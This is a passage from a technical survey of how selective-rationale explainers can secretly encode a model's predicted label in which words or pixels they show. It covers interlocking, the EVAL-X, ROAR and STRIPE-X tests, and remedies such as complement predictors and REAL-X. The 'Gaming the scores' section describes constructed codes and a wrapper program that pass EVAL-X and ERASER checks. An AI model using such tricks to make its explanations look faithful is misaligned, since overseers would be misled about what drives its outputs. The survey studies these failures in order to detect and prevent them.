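A selector that starts by choosing poor passages may also be unable to recover. Yu, Zhang and colleagues call this problem interlocking in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. The predictor trains only on what the selector shows, so it learns to use that material but stays bad at using the rest. If the selector then picks a better passage, the predictor handles it poorly and the loss rises, which pushes the selector back to its old choice.

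They illustrate this with a text of two sentences, of which the first is more informative. The table gives the loss for each combination.

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector shows sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector shows sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best combination of selector and predictor has a loss of 1. But if training reaches the combination with a loss of 2, changing only the selector raises the loss to 10, and changing only the predictor raises it to 20. Changing the selector gradually doesn't help either. If it shows sentence 1 two-thirds of the time, each predictor in the table has an average loss of 7.3.

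Yu and colleagues prove that this barrier is a general feature of the objective. For a fixed predictor, the average loss changes linearly as the selector shifts probability from one sentence to the other. If the predictor is the best one for each probability, the loss follows the lowest of these lines. This gives a concave curve, which is higher in the middle than a straight line between its ends. Its low points are therefore at the ends, where the selector always makes the same choice, and training can get stuck at the worse end.

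To provoke interlocking, they first trained the predictor on only the opening sentence of each beer review. Opening sentences usually describe appearance, while the task was to predict the rating for aroma or palate. They then trained the whole system in the usual way. For palate, a standard system like Lei and colleagues' selected the opening sentence in 64% of test reviews after 10 rounds of this initial training, 83% after 15 rounds and 100% after 20. Only 0.2% of the reviews had the relevant passage in that sentence. The system recovered more easily on aroma, where it selected the opening sentence in 15% of reviews after 10 rounds, but in 81% after 20.

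In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues put a comma or a full stop at the start of each review, so that the mark matched the label in 70%, 75% or 80% of cases. Although the relevant passages allow more accurate predictions than the mark does, for palate the system selected the opening sentence in every test review once the match reached 75%.

Neither result is an example of encoding, because a selector that always shows the opening sentence reveals nothing by its choice, and the added punctuation itself carries information about the label. But interlocking can preserve a code that has already formed. If a predictor has learned to treat full stops as a sign of praise, it will probably do badly when the selector switches to showing a real argument, and the higher loss discourages that switch.

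Better optimisation should help with interlocking, which keeps a system from reaching the best score. But Lemma 1 implies that the best score may itself belong to a code, in which case better optimisation would do harm. The masked input includes the pattern of blanks, so a code can maximise the information that the masked input gives about the label. Yu and colleagues regard the overall optimum as safe because it maximises this information, but that does not rule out a code.

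### Colour words in beer reviews

Some of the evidence from real text is only suggestive. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* trained a system like Lei and colleagues' on the parts of beer reviews that discuss appearance, penalising rationales with more than three separate pieces or more than 20% of the words. The system tended to select words for colours. One positive review praised the beer's "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", but the rationale was only "dark-brown/black color".

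According to the paper, this happens because most descriptions of appearance begin with the colour. The selector and predictor can therefore divide the colour words into two groups and use one for each label. The system reached 76.4% accuracy on held-out reviews, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full text, which the paper presents as a sign that the code did not generalise.

The paper calls the colour words a clue to degeneration, which seems suitably cautious. Reviewers may prefer the look of some colours, in which case the words are weak but genuine evidence. A tight limit on length can also reduce accuracy even when the selector and predictor share no code.

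### Giving the selector the predicted label

The evidence is stronger for a second design in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. A selector often has difficulty selecting the right words because it must also infer which label they should support. The researchers therefore trained an ordinary classifier on the full text and gave its predicted label to the selector as an extra input. They expected this to improve accuracy but worsen degeneration, and they tested the design with and without a countermeasure. The table shows the results without it.

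| Measure | Ordinary selector | Selector with predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| Full reviews: accuracy | 82.1% | 87.1% |
| Full reviews: selected words that people had also marked | 86.1% | 68.4% |
| Appearance text only: accuracy | 81.4% | 87.0% |
| Appearance text only: accuracy of a new predictor on the hidden words | 74.6% | 85.8% |

The predicted label makes a code much easier to learn, even though the selector could compute the label itself from the same text. An ordinary selector has to learn both to classify the text and to signal the result, whereas this one only has to learn to signal the label it is given. The more accurate the classifier becomes, the more that signal helps the predictor. For the scathing beer review quoted earlier, the rationale from this design was ". looks", "no" and "no".

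The last two rows of the table are the most informative. The predictor reached 87.0% accuracy using only the selected words, almost matching the 87.1% of a classifier that read all the appearance text. Yet a new predictor reached 85.8% on the words the selector had left out, compared with 83.1% when the researchers removed a similar number of words at random. The selector had therefore removed less usable evidence than a random choice would have, even though the original predictor needed only the selected words. A code easily explains this combination, but it is hard to see how the selected words alone could.

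*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* suggests that such codes are less likely when labels are more detailed, because the selector then receives more informative feedback. In the ordinary design, 90.1% of the selected words matched those that people had marked when the model was trained to predict numerical ratings, as Lei and colleagues had done, compared with 86.1% when it was trained to predict one of two classes. But the problem persisted on a task with 19 possible relations between two words in a sentence, where giving the selector the predicted label raised accuracy on the hidden words from 36.8% to 56.6%.

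Explanation methods can also misuse the predicted label without joint training. The widely used methods SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM score how strongly each feature supports a class the user chooses, often the one the model predicted. *Don't be fooled* shows that this kind of explanation can make the predicted class look more likely than it is given the full input, by leaving out features that count against that class.

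In the paper's example, a model gives a patient a 52% risk of death. A doctor short of time reads only the passages of the clinical notes that the method highlights as support for this prediction. The doctor may then miss passages that point to a lower risk and could matter for the patient's care. The predicted label has shaped the selection here, even though no second network has learned a code.

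### How selections respond to small changes in wording

If rationales followed the meaning of a text, replacing a word with a near-synonym should seldom change them. Zheng and colleagues tested this and found that about a quarter to a third of swaps changed the rationale. A language model proposed replacements that fitted the sentence, and the researchers kept only those also listed in a dictionary of synonyms. People reviewed 100 of the altered sentences and judged that 91 had kept their sentiment and that the original rationale was still adequate for all 91.

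The changes occurred throughout the text. In the less stable model, they often affected words five or more places from the swap, and even prepositions and words such as "the". That model was also more accurate, scoring 47.3% on a five-class task compared with the other model's 43.3%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but two models are too few to establish one.

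They also suggest that unstable choices could serve as subtle cues to the predictor. Their test can't show whether this happened, because they counted only swaps that left the prediction unchanged. A selector that used one mask per label would have kept the same mask after those swaps. A changed mask could mean that the selector used many masks for each label, or only that it was sensitive to noise.

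Participants in the user study did little better than guessing, even after seeing ten real examples of the model's selections. The study is similarly limited, though, because it did not test whether those selections encoded the label.

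## Measuring how much of the accuracy comes from the selection

A jointly trained predictor may rely on the selected values or on the fact that the selector chose them, and its accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. Researchers can separate them with a second model, an evaluator, which predicts the label from the same selected values but has never trained on the selector's choices. The gap between the two models' accuracies measures how much the selection contributes. For example, suppose a selector shows one particular background pixel for every image of a seven. The original predictor has learned to predict "seven" when shown that pixel, but the evaluator can only guess, because the pixel is black and most other digits are also black there.

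In the notation used to define encoding, an ideal predictor outputs P(y | x[S], E) and an ideal evaluator outputs P(y | x[S]). The comparison is the average, over inputs and their correct labels, of

log P(y | x[S], E) − log P(y | x[S])

This average is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the selector does not encode. For the pneumonia code, it is one bit if both diagnoses are equally common and the patient's record determines which one applies. For the three-bit selector, it is 0.17 bits, the difference between the losses of 0.64 and 0.47 bits found earlier.

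### How EVAL-X works

*Have We Learned to Explain?* introduced EVAL-X to estimate the second of these probabilities. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each training input, toss a fair coin for every feature to decide whether to keep it. The tosses ignore the input, so the resulting mask carries no information about the label.
2. Replace the other features with a special value that never occurs in the data, and train the evaluator to predict the true label from the result.
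3. Repeat this with fresh coin tosses throughout training, then freeze the evaluator.
4. Run the selector on test inputs, give the evaluator only the selected values, and compare its predictions with the true labels.

The first three steps maximise the average of log q(y | m(x, r)), where r is the random mask, m(x, r) is the masked input and q is the evaluator's probability for the correct label. The joint objective has almost the same form, except that its mask depends on x. Because r doesn't depend on x, the pattern of blanks doesn't help the evaluator predict the label. The paper proves that the best possible evaluator outputs P(y | x[S]) for every set S.

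One evaluator can score any explanation method on the same data. *Don't be fooled* uses the same kind of evaluator for methods that rank features rather than select a fixed set. It gives the evaluator a growing share of the top-ranked features and averages the log-probability of the correct label over all the shares.

### Handwritten digits and chest X-rays

For the handwritten digits, *Have We Learned to Explain?* used the setting for each method that selected the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of that of a model that saw the whole image. That model's accuracy was 97.8%. BASE-X is a jointly trained system that the researchers built as a control. REAL-X, their own method, trains its predictor on random masks.

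| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X selected one pixel per image. The evaluator was only as accurate as one that always answered "1", the most common digit in the test set, which makes up 11.35% of the images.

The other drops in accuracy are harder to interpret. BASE-X showed few or no pixels for the digits 1 and 7, which looks like a code for the label. INVASE, according to the paper, trained poorly on so many features and selected nearly the same pixels for every digit. A selector that always shows the same pixels cannot encode the label, so either small variations in INVASE's choices carried a lot of information, or the evaluator made poor use of the pixels it received.

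Even REAL-X lost seven points, though its predictor never trains on the selector's choices and so can't have learned a code from them. A likely cause is that the selector learned to pick pixels that suit its own predictor's errors, which a separately trained evaluator does not share. A gap of a few points is therefore weak evidence of a code.

The X-ray experiment used 5,600 images from a public collection, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. The methods selected blocks of pixels and were tested on 300 images. L2X's own predictor was 75.0% accurate, compared with 78.0% for a model that saw the full image, but its selections scored only 54.0% under EVAL-X. BASE-X fell from 74.3% to 51.7% in the same comparison, and INVASE scored 52.3% under EVAL-X. With 300 test images, chance alone shifts a score by about three points, so none of the three EVAL-X scores is clearly better than guessing.

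Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections for 50 of the test images by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. They saw the selections for each image in random order and could rank them as tied. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. Doctors diagnose the condition from the outline of the heart and its width relative to the chest, and the jointly trained methods often left those areas out.

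The rankings suggest that the three jointly trained methods selected little usable evidence. They can't rule out encoding in REAL-X's selections, because a selector can pick sensible evidence and still signal a decision by its choice, as Zheng and colleagues' disguised selector does.

The gaps are much smaller when a system only leaves out a control-flow feature. On the artificial data with eleven features, INVASE's accuracy fell by 1.8 to 4.5 points under EVAL-X. In two of the three versions of the task, EVAL-X was slightly more accurate on L2X's selections than L2X's own predictor. An ideal predictor would always be at least as accurate as EVAL-X, so the gap also reflects how well each network has trained.

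### One pixel and an evaluator trained on half the image

The proof that EVAL-X finds the right probabilities assumes that training reaches the optimum for every possible mask, but a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ masks. When each pixel has an even chance of staying visible, nearly every training image shows between 350 and 434 pixels, and an image with a single visible pixel practically never occurs. L2X's single-pixel selections were therefore unlike anything in the evaluator's training, and the 11.4% may partly reflect a network that gives the same answer to any unfamiliar input.

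In the paper's appendix, the researchers checked the evaluator only on the data with eleven features. Eleven features give 2,048 possible masks, so with 10,000 training records each mask comes up about five times in every pass through the data. The researchers trained a separate model for each mask and compared these models with EVAL-X by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. EVAL-X had a lower AUROC in every comparison, by 0.001 to 0.027.

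The paper describes the order of the methods as unchanged, but L2X and INVASE swap places in one version of the task. L2X scores 0.742 and INVASE 0.740 under EVAL-X, compared with 0.759 and 0.767 under the separate models. The errors are small, but many of the differences between methods are small too. The check also provides little evidence about digits, where training covers only a tiny fraction of the masks. Ellinson and colleagues raise the same difficulty about REAL-X's predictor, because the number of feature sets it must handle grows exponentially with the number of features.

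The evaluator's errors can explain little of the fall in accuracy for L2X. A better evaluator might get more than 11.4% from one pixel, but it could not get close to 96% from a background pixel that is black for almost every digit. For INVASE and BASE-X, however, the evaluator's errors could explain a substantial part of the fall.

Puli and colleagues reduce the mismatch in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. They list the masks that a selector produces, pair them with inputs at random, and train the evaluator on the masked inputs. These have selections of the right size and shape, and the random pairing prevents the evaluator from learning which labels go with which mask. For L2X's digits, this would mean training on single pixels.

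### Why retraining can reward a code

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to test methods that rank pixels by importance. They replaced the top-ranked pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, retrained the network from scratch on the altered images, and measured how far its accuracy fell. A larger fall indicates a better ranking, because the removed pixels held information that the network couldn't get from the rest of the image.

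Retraining separates the effect of losing information from the effect of seeing unfamiliar images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a standard network reached 76.68% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, but a network trained on such images still reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliarity of the altered images rather than from lost information. With retraining, many popular methods for ranking pixels by importance did no better than a random ranking.

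But the new network trains on the selector's choices, which an evaluator meant to detect encoding must avoid. If we keep only the pixels that L2X selects and train a new network on the resulting images, that network can learn which position stands for which digit, as L2X's own predictor did, and might again reach 96%. *Have We Learned to Explain?* makes this objection to ROAR.

When the test removes the selected pixels, as in Hooker and colleagues' version, the distortion can go the other way. A method that marks a dog precisely leaves a dog-shaped hole, from which the new network can recognise the dog. Its accuracy stays high, and the method gets a poor score for a good explanation. Rong and colleagues split what the altered image reveals about the class into three terms:

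I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here x′ is the altered image, C the class, M the mask, and I the information that one variable gives about another. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third cancels the second to the extent that the altered image hides the mask. If anyone can reconstruct the mask from the altered image, as with patches of a single flat colour, the third term is zero and all of the mask's information stays in the total.

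Their alternative, ROAD, makes the removed pixels hard to detect. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that ROAD fills them by noisy linear imputation, which estimates each pixel from its surroundings and adds noise, so that a network can no longer infer the class from the mask. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses ROAD as a check against leakage on ImageNet. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry importance maps. ROAD protects a comparison of methods from the mask's influence, but it doesn't measure how much a given selection encodes about the class.

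A retrained network can still help find codes if we compare its accuracy with that of an evaluator such as EVAL-X. Because the network is trained on the selected values, it estimates P(y | x[S], E), and the amount by which its accuracy exceeds the evaluator's is an estimate of the encoding. This also works for explanation methods that have no predictor of their own. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) made a similar comparison on artificial data whose labels follow logical formulas, so the accuracy that the visible inputs support can be calculated. Retrained networks exceeded that accuracy for several common methods, most consistently on the more complicated formulas, and the paper concludes that the masks carried the information the visible inputs lacked.

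### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues define two standards for a score meant to detect encoding. A weak detector never gives its best possible score to a selection that encodes. A strong detector scores every selection that encodes lower than every selection that does not.

ROAR fails even the weak standard, and it can fail without any network learning a code. In the three-bit example, removing the selected bit leaves c and the irrelevant bit, which together give no information about the label. No network can predict the label from them, so ROAR gives the selector its highest score.

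Puli and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a score they call FRESH, which deletes the selected inputs and predicts the label from the rest. The name is misleading because the original FRESH system, by Jain and colleagues, instead trains and tests its classifier only on the selected snippets. The proof therefore does not apply to the original system, but that system would fail on the same example if we used its classifier's performance as the score. The classifier would receive a single bit that equals the label 90% of the time, and it would learn this rate from the snippets. No classifier could do better even with all three bits, so the encoding selector would again get the best possible score.

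EVAL-X meets the weak standard. In the version Puli and colleagues analyse, its score is the average of log P(y | x[S]), which is highest when the selected values predict the label as well as the full input does. The hidden values then add no information about the label, and neither does the selector's choice, because it depends only on the input.

The guarantee covers only the best possible score, and a limit on length can prevent any selector from reaching it. If a selector may show only one of the three bits, switching between a and b scores −0.64 bits, always showing a scores −0.88, and always showing c scores −1. EVAL-X therefore ranks the switching selector first, even though it encodes and the other two do not, so EVAL-X is not a strong detector.

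The guarantee also depends on using log-probabilities. In the three-bit example, an evaluator is right 90% of the time, as often as a predictor that knows the code, and the only difference is that the evaluator is less confident. When Puli and colleagues measured EVAL-X by accuracy or AUROC in simulations, several encoding selectors matched the best possible score. These are the two measures that *Have We Learned to Explain?* reported. A large fall in accuracy is therefore good evidence of a code, but a code can be present without such a fall.

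A selector that always shows the same blank corner of an image never encodes. If a selector always shows the strongest word of praise in a review, its choice reveals a little about the hidden words. A strong detector must therefore rank the first selector above the second, although few readers would prefer the blank corner. This makes strong detection suitable for finding encoding, but less suited to choosing the most useful explanation.

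### The penalty in STRIPE-X

To obtain a strong detector, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × ENCODE-METER

ENCODE-METER is the average information that the selector's choice gives about the label once the selected values are known. It is zero exactly when the selector does not encode. In the three-bit example, it is the 0.15 bits calculated earlier. This is slightly smaller than the 0.17-bit gap between predictor and evaluator because ENCODE-METER also averages over cases where the selector would have chosen something else. The number α sets the weight of the penalty.

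To estimate the penalty, they train a model to predict from the values at S whether the selector will choose the set S, sometimes with the label as an extra input. If the label improves these predictions, the choice depends on the label in a way that the values at S don't explain. ENCODE-METER measures the size of this improvement.

A selection that does not encode can never score worse than a guess based on how common each label is, so an exact STRIPE-X score below that guess's score proves encoding. For two equally common labels, the threshold is −1 bit, or −0.69 in the natural logarithms that Puli and colleagues use.

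A score above the threshold doesn't prove that a selector is free of encoding, because the penalty for slight encoding may be too small to bring the score below it. They prove that a large enough α will separate any given selector that encodes from any given one that doesn't. But the α required grows without limit as the encoding gets weaker, so no single value works for all selectors. They used α = 20, which had separated the two kinds in cases where they knew which selectors encoded. With two equally common labels, this α guarantees a score below the threshold only if the selection supplies more than about 0.05 bits of information about the label.

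### Cats and dogs

Puli and colleagues tested the scores on images made of four patches. The two left patches show a colour, and the two right patches each show a cat or a dog. If the colour is blue, the upper animal determines the label, and if it is red, the lower one does. They compared five selectors. Higher values are better in every column.

| What the selector shows | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
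|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that determines the label | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| One of the two colour patches, depending on the predicted label | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best matches the predicted label | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The animal that determines the label, without the colour | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

The first two selectors do not encode, and the other three do. ROAR gives two of the encoding selectors the same score as the best explanation. EVAL-X ranks the best explanation first but ranks those two above the selector that always shows the lower animal. STRIPE-X scores all three encoding selectors below both non-encoding selectors and below −0.69.

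The figures also show that the estimates are rough. The colour and the right animal determine the label, so an ideal evaluator would give the first selector a score close to 0 instead of −0.34. For the last selector, the difference between its two scores implies an ENCODE-METER of about 0.02. The exact value is about 0.22 if cats and dogs are equally common and the colour is as often blue as red, so the estimate is only around a tenth of what it should be. With a weight below about 12, this selector would have stayed above the threshold.

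STRIPE-X still gave the right order here, and the researchers later used it to find encoding in explanations written by the language model Llama 3.

### Gaming the scores

A score may work well on existing methods but fail on a method designed to do well on it. Hsia and colleagues built two simple codes that pass EVAL-X. They used long film reviews and a classifier that was 92.5% accurate, and counted a code as detected if accuracy fell by more than 10% under EVAL-X.

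Their first code, a case of encoding by prediction, selects the words in the review that are most typical of the predicted label in the training data. It needs no access to the evaluator. With one word per review, accuracy under EVAL-X was 61.5%, so the test detected the code. With ten words it was 83.7%, just above the cutoff, and with 100 words it was 92.4%. In every case the selection revealed the predicted label perfectly.

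The second code uses the evaluator to try the words of the review one at a time, and shows one for which the evaluator outputs the classifier's predicted label. The accuracy under EVAL-X then equals the classifier's own, even though the explanation is only one word long. Someone without access to the evaluator can train substitutes, because the training procedure is public and simple. With four substitutes voting on which words to show, the code passed the accuracy test for explanations of 50 words or more.

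These results are consistent with the proof that EVAL-X is a weak detector, because the proof concerns exact log-probabilities, whereas Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy with a trained network. The words in the first code also support the predicted label, so a high EVAL-X score correctly reflects the evidence they provide for it. But Hsia and colleagues chose those words using nothing from the classifier except its final answer, so a high score cannot show that the words explain how the classifier reached that answer.

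Hsia and colleagues also gamed two scores from ERASER, a benchmark for rationales. Both scores use the original model's confidence in its predicted label instead of a separate evaluator. Sufficiency is the model's confidence when it receives only the rationale, minus its confidence on the full text. Comprehensiveness is its confidence on the full text, minus its confidence when the rationale is removed. High values are supposed to mean that the rationale contains what the model needs.

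Rationales and leftovers look different from full texts, so a network can learn to recognise them. Hsia and colleagues wrapped the model in a program that first classifies its input as a full text, a rationale or a leftover. If the input is a full text, the program returns the original model's answer. Otherwise, it identifies the predicted label and reports full confidence in that label for a rationale, or zero confidence for a leftover.

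The wrapper left the predictions and rationales for complete film reviews unchanged, but it raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales from 0.18 to 0.89. Even randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65 on this measure, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the wrapper. The wrapper exploits the same kind of unfamiliar input that led Hooker and colleagues to retrain their networks.

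### Errors in the evaluator

Poor estimation can produce a similar failure by accident. Puli and colleagues construct a case with four features, in which the label is 1 exactly when the second and third differ, and the first and fourth are noise. Suppose the evaluator has wrongly learned to predict 1 with certainty when given only the first feature, and 0 when given only the fourth. A selector that shows the first feature when the label is 1 and the fourth when it is 0 then gets a perfect EVAL-X score, although it shows only noise.

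An evaluator that uses real evidence poorly, as may have happened with INVASE's pixels, can therefore make a selection of that evidence look like a code. It can also make a code look like real evidence if its errors happen to match the selector's choices, which is more likely when the selector was tuned against the same evaluator or a close copy. One warning sign is a selection that scores higher than the full input, since with exact probabilities this could happen only if the selector had access to the true label. Puli and colleagues point to such a result for retinal images in *Don't be fooled* and attribute it to poor estimation.

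Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, avoid training an evaluator. They turn an explanation directly into a predictor by adding up the effects it assigns to each feature, then check how well the sum reproduces the model's outputs on new data. They fit only an overall level, because a flexible learner could recover information that the explanation lacks. The same concern led from ROAR to EVAL-X. But their test requires an explanation that gives each feature a numerical effect, such as those from SHAP or LIME, so it doesn't work for a mask, which only specifies which features to show.

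Artificial data are another way to avoid this problem, because the researchers who generated the labels know which features matter. Ellinson and colleagues could therefore count how often each method left out the deciding feature. Nobody has a list of the relevant features for real reviews or X-rays, so the size of a leak there remains an estimate that depends on the evaluator.

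## Training and design changes that keep the label out of the selection

Tests such as EVAL-X and STRIPE-X can expose a leak after training, but they do not fix it. Most proposed remedies change the training so that a selection that encodes the label scores worse than one that shows real evidence. SUWR, by Oosterhuis and colleagues, instead limits the selector's input so that it has no hidden values to encode.

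### Penalising evidence left outside the rationale

A selector that shows only the first or last word of a review leaves almost all of the evidence in the unselected text. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* therefore adds a third network, the complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from the review with the rationale blanked out. Training rewards the selector when the ordinary predictor predicts the label accurately and the complement predictor predicts it poorly.

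Let A be the loss of the ordinary predictor and B the loss of the complement predictor. Besides A and the usual penalties on long or scattered rationales, the selector's cost includes the term

λ max(A − B + h, 0)

This term is 0 when B exceeds A by at least the margin h. Suppose that two labels are equally common and that the full review determines which one applies. With the first-word code, both losses are close to 0, so the term is about λh. If the rationale contains all the evidence, the complement predictor can do no better than chance, so its loss is 1 bit and the term is 0 for any h up to 1.

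The complement predictor's input also shows where the blanks are. A missing first word reveals the label just as a lone first word does, so the complement predictor can use a positional code as easily as the ordinary predictor can. The extra term therefore penalises such a code even when the words outside the rationale express no opinion.

The paper reports that adding the third network, the complement predictor, improved both the accuracy and the rationales of a system like Lei and colleagues'. The addition matters even more for the selector that receives the predicted label, which had left much usable evidence in the hidden words. With the complement predictor, that design's rationale for the scathing beer review became "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

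*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* also proves that a selector minimises the training objective if its rationales predict the label as well as the full text does, leave the complement predictor at least h more uncertain, and stay within the limits on length and breaks. But a selector can meet all three conditions and still encode the label in its choice of text.

The three-bit selector, which shows a or b depending on the hidden bit c, passes complement control for any h up to 0.53. The bits it hides give no information about the label, which is also why ROAR fails to detect it. The complement predictor is therefore left with 1 bit of uncertainty, while the ordinary predictor, which has learned what the selection means, is left with 0.47 bits. A selector that also showed c would fail under a one-bit length limit. Complement control works against codes that leave evidence about the label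 in the hidden input, but it does not correct for a control-flow feature missing from the explanation.

Repetitive text causes another difficulty, because a short rationale can't contain all the evidence in it. The complement predictor will therefore do fairly well whatever the selector shows. The beer reviews, for example, remained fairly easy to classify even after the researchers removed words at random. For such text, the designer must allow longer rationales or choose a small h, which also permits more encoding.

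### A rival selector for each class

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, train selectors to compete with each other. Their system, CAR, selects evidence for each possible label separately, much as a person might list the pros and cons of a product.

For the label "positive", CAR trains three networks. One selector picks words from positive reviews, and a rival selector picks words from negative ones. A discriminator sees only the picked words and estimates the probability that they came from a positive review. Training rewards both selectors for raising that estimate. Three more networks do the same for the label "negative".

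A punctuation code fails in this game because the rival can copy it. Suppose the first selector shows a full stop from every positive review. Negative reviews also contain full stops, so the rival can do the same, and the discriminator can only guess. Now suppose "superb" occurs in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. If the first selector shows the word wherever it occurs, the rival can match it in only 5% of its reviews. If there are equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a review for which "superb" is shown has a 0.30/0.35, or 86%, probability of being positive. The first selector therefore does best by showing words that are much more common in positive reviews.

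Chang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which a text is an unordered collection of words, words occur independently of one another within each class, and the selectors choose each word independently. In this case, the rival's best response is to select each word as often as the first selector does, or as often as the word occurs in the rival's own texts, whichever is less.

These assumptions exclude codes based on word order, but the same reasoning seems to apply to such codes because every review has a first word that a rival could show. The assumptions also exclude features that matter only in combination with others. The bit c is equally common under both labels, so looking for features more common in one class gives no reason to show it.

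In experiments on beer and other reviews, CAR found rationales for both labels that agreed well with human judgement. The user names a label and CAR returns the text that best supports it, whether or not the label is correct, so these rationales don't quite explain a prediction. Zheng and colleagues' disguised selector reveals its verdict by showing either praise or criticism. A system that shows the strongest praise and the strongest criticism for every review removes this form of encoding.

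CAR also uses its selector networks differently from how it trains them. During training, each network receives the true label as an extra input, which determines whether it acts as the first selector or as the rival. The true label of a new review is unknown, so CAR always uses the first selector's setting. When someone asks CAR to make the positive case for a negative review, it therefore uses a setting trained only on positive reviews. Chang and colleagues argue that both settings end up following the same strategy, but this depends on how close training comes to the ideal outcome.

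### Training the predictor separately

If a code arises because two networks adapt to each other, we might train them separately, as Jain and colleagues did in FRESH. They first trained an ordinary classifier on full texts, then used an existing explanation method, such as attention or gradients, to score the words in each text. They kept the highest-scoring words or passage and trained a second classifier on these snippets alone. They found that this simple procedure predicted better than systems trained end to end.

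FRESH removes the feedback that strengthens a code, because the second classifier's errors are never used to train the selector. But the second classifier can still learn whatever the selection reveals about the label, and Rong and colleagues' tests on photographs suggest that a selection can reveal a lot. A text snippet without blanks hides the original positions of its words, so those positions can't reveal the label. However, the first classifier's scores are based on the full text and may favour words that match its predicted label. The second classifier can then treat those words as more reliable than they are.

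*Have We Learned to Explain?* proposes REAL-X, which separates the two networks more strictly. REAL-X trains its predictor on random masks, as EVAL-X trains its evaluator, and never on the selector's choices. The selector still maximises the joint objective, but the predictor can no longer learn a code from its selections. If the selector showed the same background pixel for every image of a seven, it would gain nothing, because the predictor would not have learned to link that pixel to the label.

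This also rewards the selector for showing control-flow features. On the eleven-feature data, REAL-X selected the deciding feature in every case and found between 93.5% and 98.4% of all relevant features, compared with 75.6% to 86.3% for the three jointly trained systems. But it also selected more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7% of its selections in one version of the task, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. Oosterhuis and colleagues repeated this version with the same penalty weight and measured 41.9% for REAL-X, while Ellinson and colleagues measured 15%, so its precision seems to vary considerably between implementations.

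### What REAL-X still leaks

REAL-X prevents the predictor from learning a code, but the selector still reads the whole input and can use values it hides to choose what to show. Puli and colleagues tested this by allowing REAL-X to show only one feature. They ran simulations with five features, where the third decides whether the first or the second determines the label. On at least 80% of inputs, REAL-X made the same selection as a selector that omits the third feature. The selections matched on all the images of cats and dogs, where REAL-X always showed the relevant animal and never the colour that made it relevant.

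The omission comes from the objective and the limit on length, so better training would not have prevented it. For the simulations, Puli and colleagues did not train a selector network. They searched directly for the feature with the best score for each possible input, rounding the inputs to whole numbers where necessary.

The three-bit example explains why REAL-X shows the deciding feature in one experiment and leaves it out in another. Because its predictor relies only on the shown values, REAL-X gains from showing c as long as the penalty for an extra feature is below the 0.17 bits calculated earlier. With a higher penalty or a limit of one feature, it omits c, and anyone who knows how the selector works can then infer c from the selection.

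The selector can also leak the label through a predictor that has never learned a code. In the earlier example, the label is the sum of two fair bits. If training uses squared error, a predictor trained on random masks learns to output 1 when both bits are hidden, because 1 is the average label. The selector can then hide both bits when they differ, since their sum is 1, and show both when they are equal. The predictions are perfect although the selector shows only one bit on average. A leak-free selector that showed one bit on average would have a mean squared error of 0.25.

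In this example, the blank input means "the label is 1", and the predictor gives the right answer without learning that meaning. Something similar may have happened when Oosterhuis and colleagues adapted REAL-X to squared error and ran it on a task with ten bits. REAL-X's errors were lower than any leak-free selector could achieve with the same number of features.

### Attacking meaningless patterns

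Liu and colleagues keep the joint training but add an attacker, the network they had used to push ordinary systems towards the wrong label. The predictor then learns to treat the attacker's words as uninformative. For two labels, its loss is

H(Y, p(Z)) + H([0.5, 0.5], p(Z′))

Here Z is the ordinary rationale, Z′ is the attacker's selection, p is the predictor's output and H is the cross-entropy between the target and that output. The first term rewards correct predictions from the rationale. The second is lowest when the predictor assigns each label a probability of 0.5 from the attacker's selection.

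A selector could encode the label by showing a full stop for every positive review, but the attacker can find a full stop in every negative review. If reviews of both kinds are equally common and the two terms have equal weight, the predictor's best response to a full stop is halfway between 100% and 50%, a 75% probability of "positive". Because the code no longer supports a confident prediction, the selector does better by switching to words that the attacker can't find as easily in the opposite class. For example, "superb" would keep a probability of about 93% if the selector showed it in 30% of positive reviews and the attacker found it in 5% of negative ones.

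This is close to the class-wise game, since both methods search texts of one class for apparent signs of the other. Both also reduce the weight the predictor gives to some real evidence. For example, a negative review may contain sincere praise, which the attacker will select. The predictor then learns to give that praise slightly less weight, even in a positive review.

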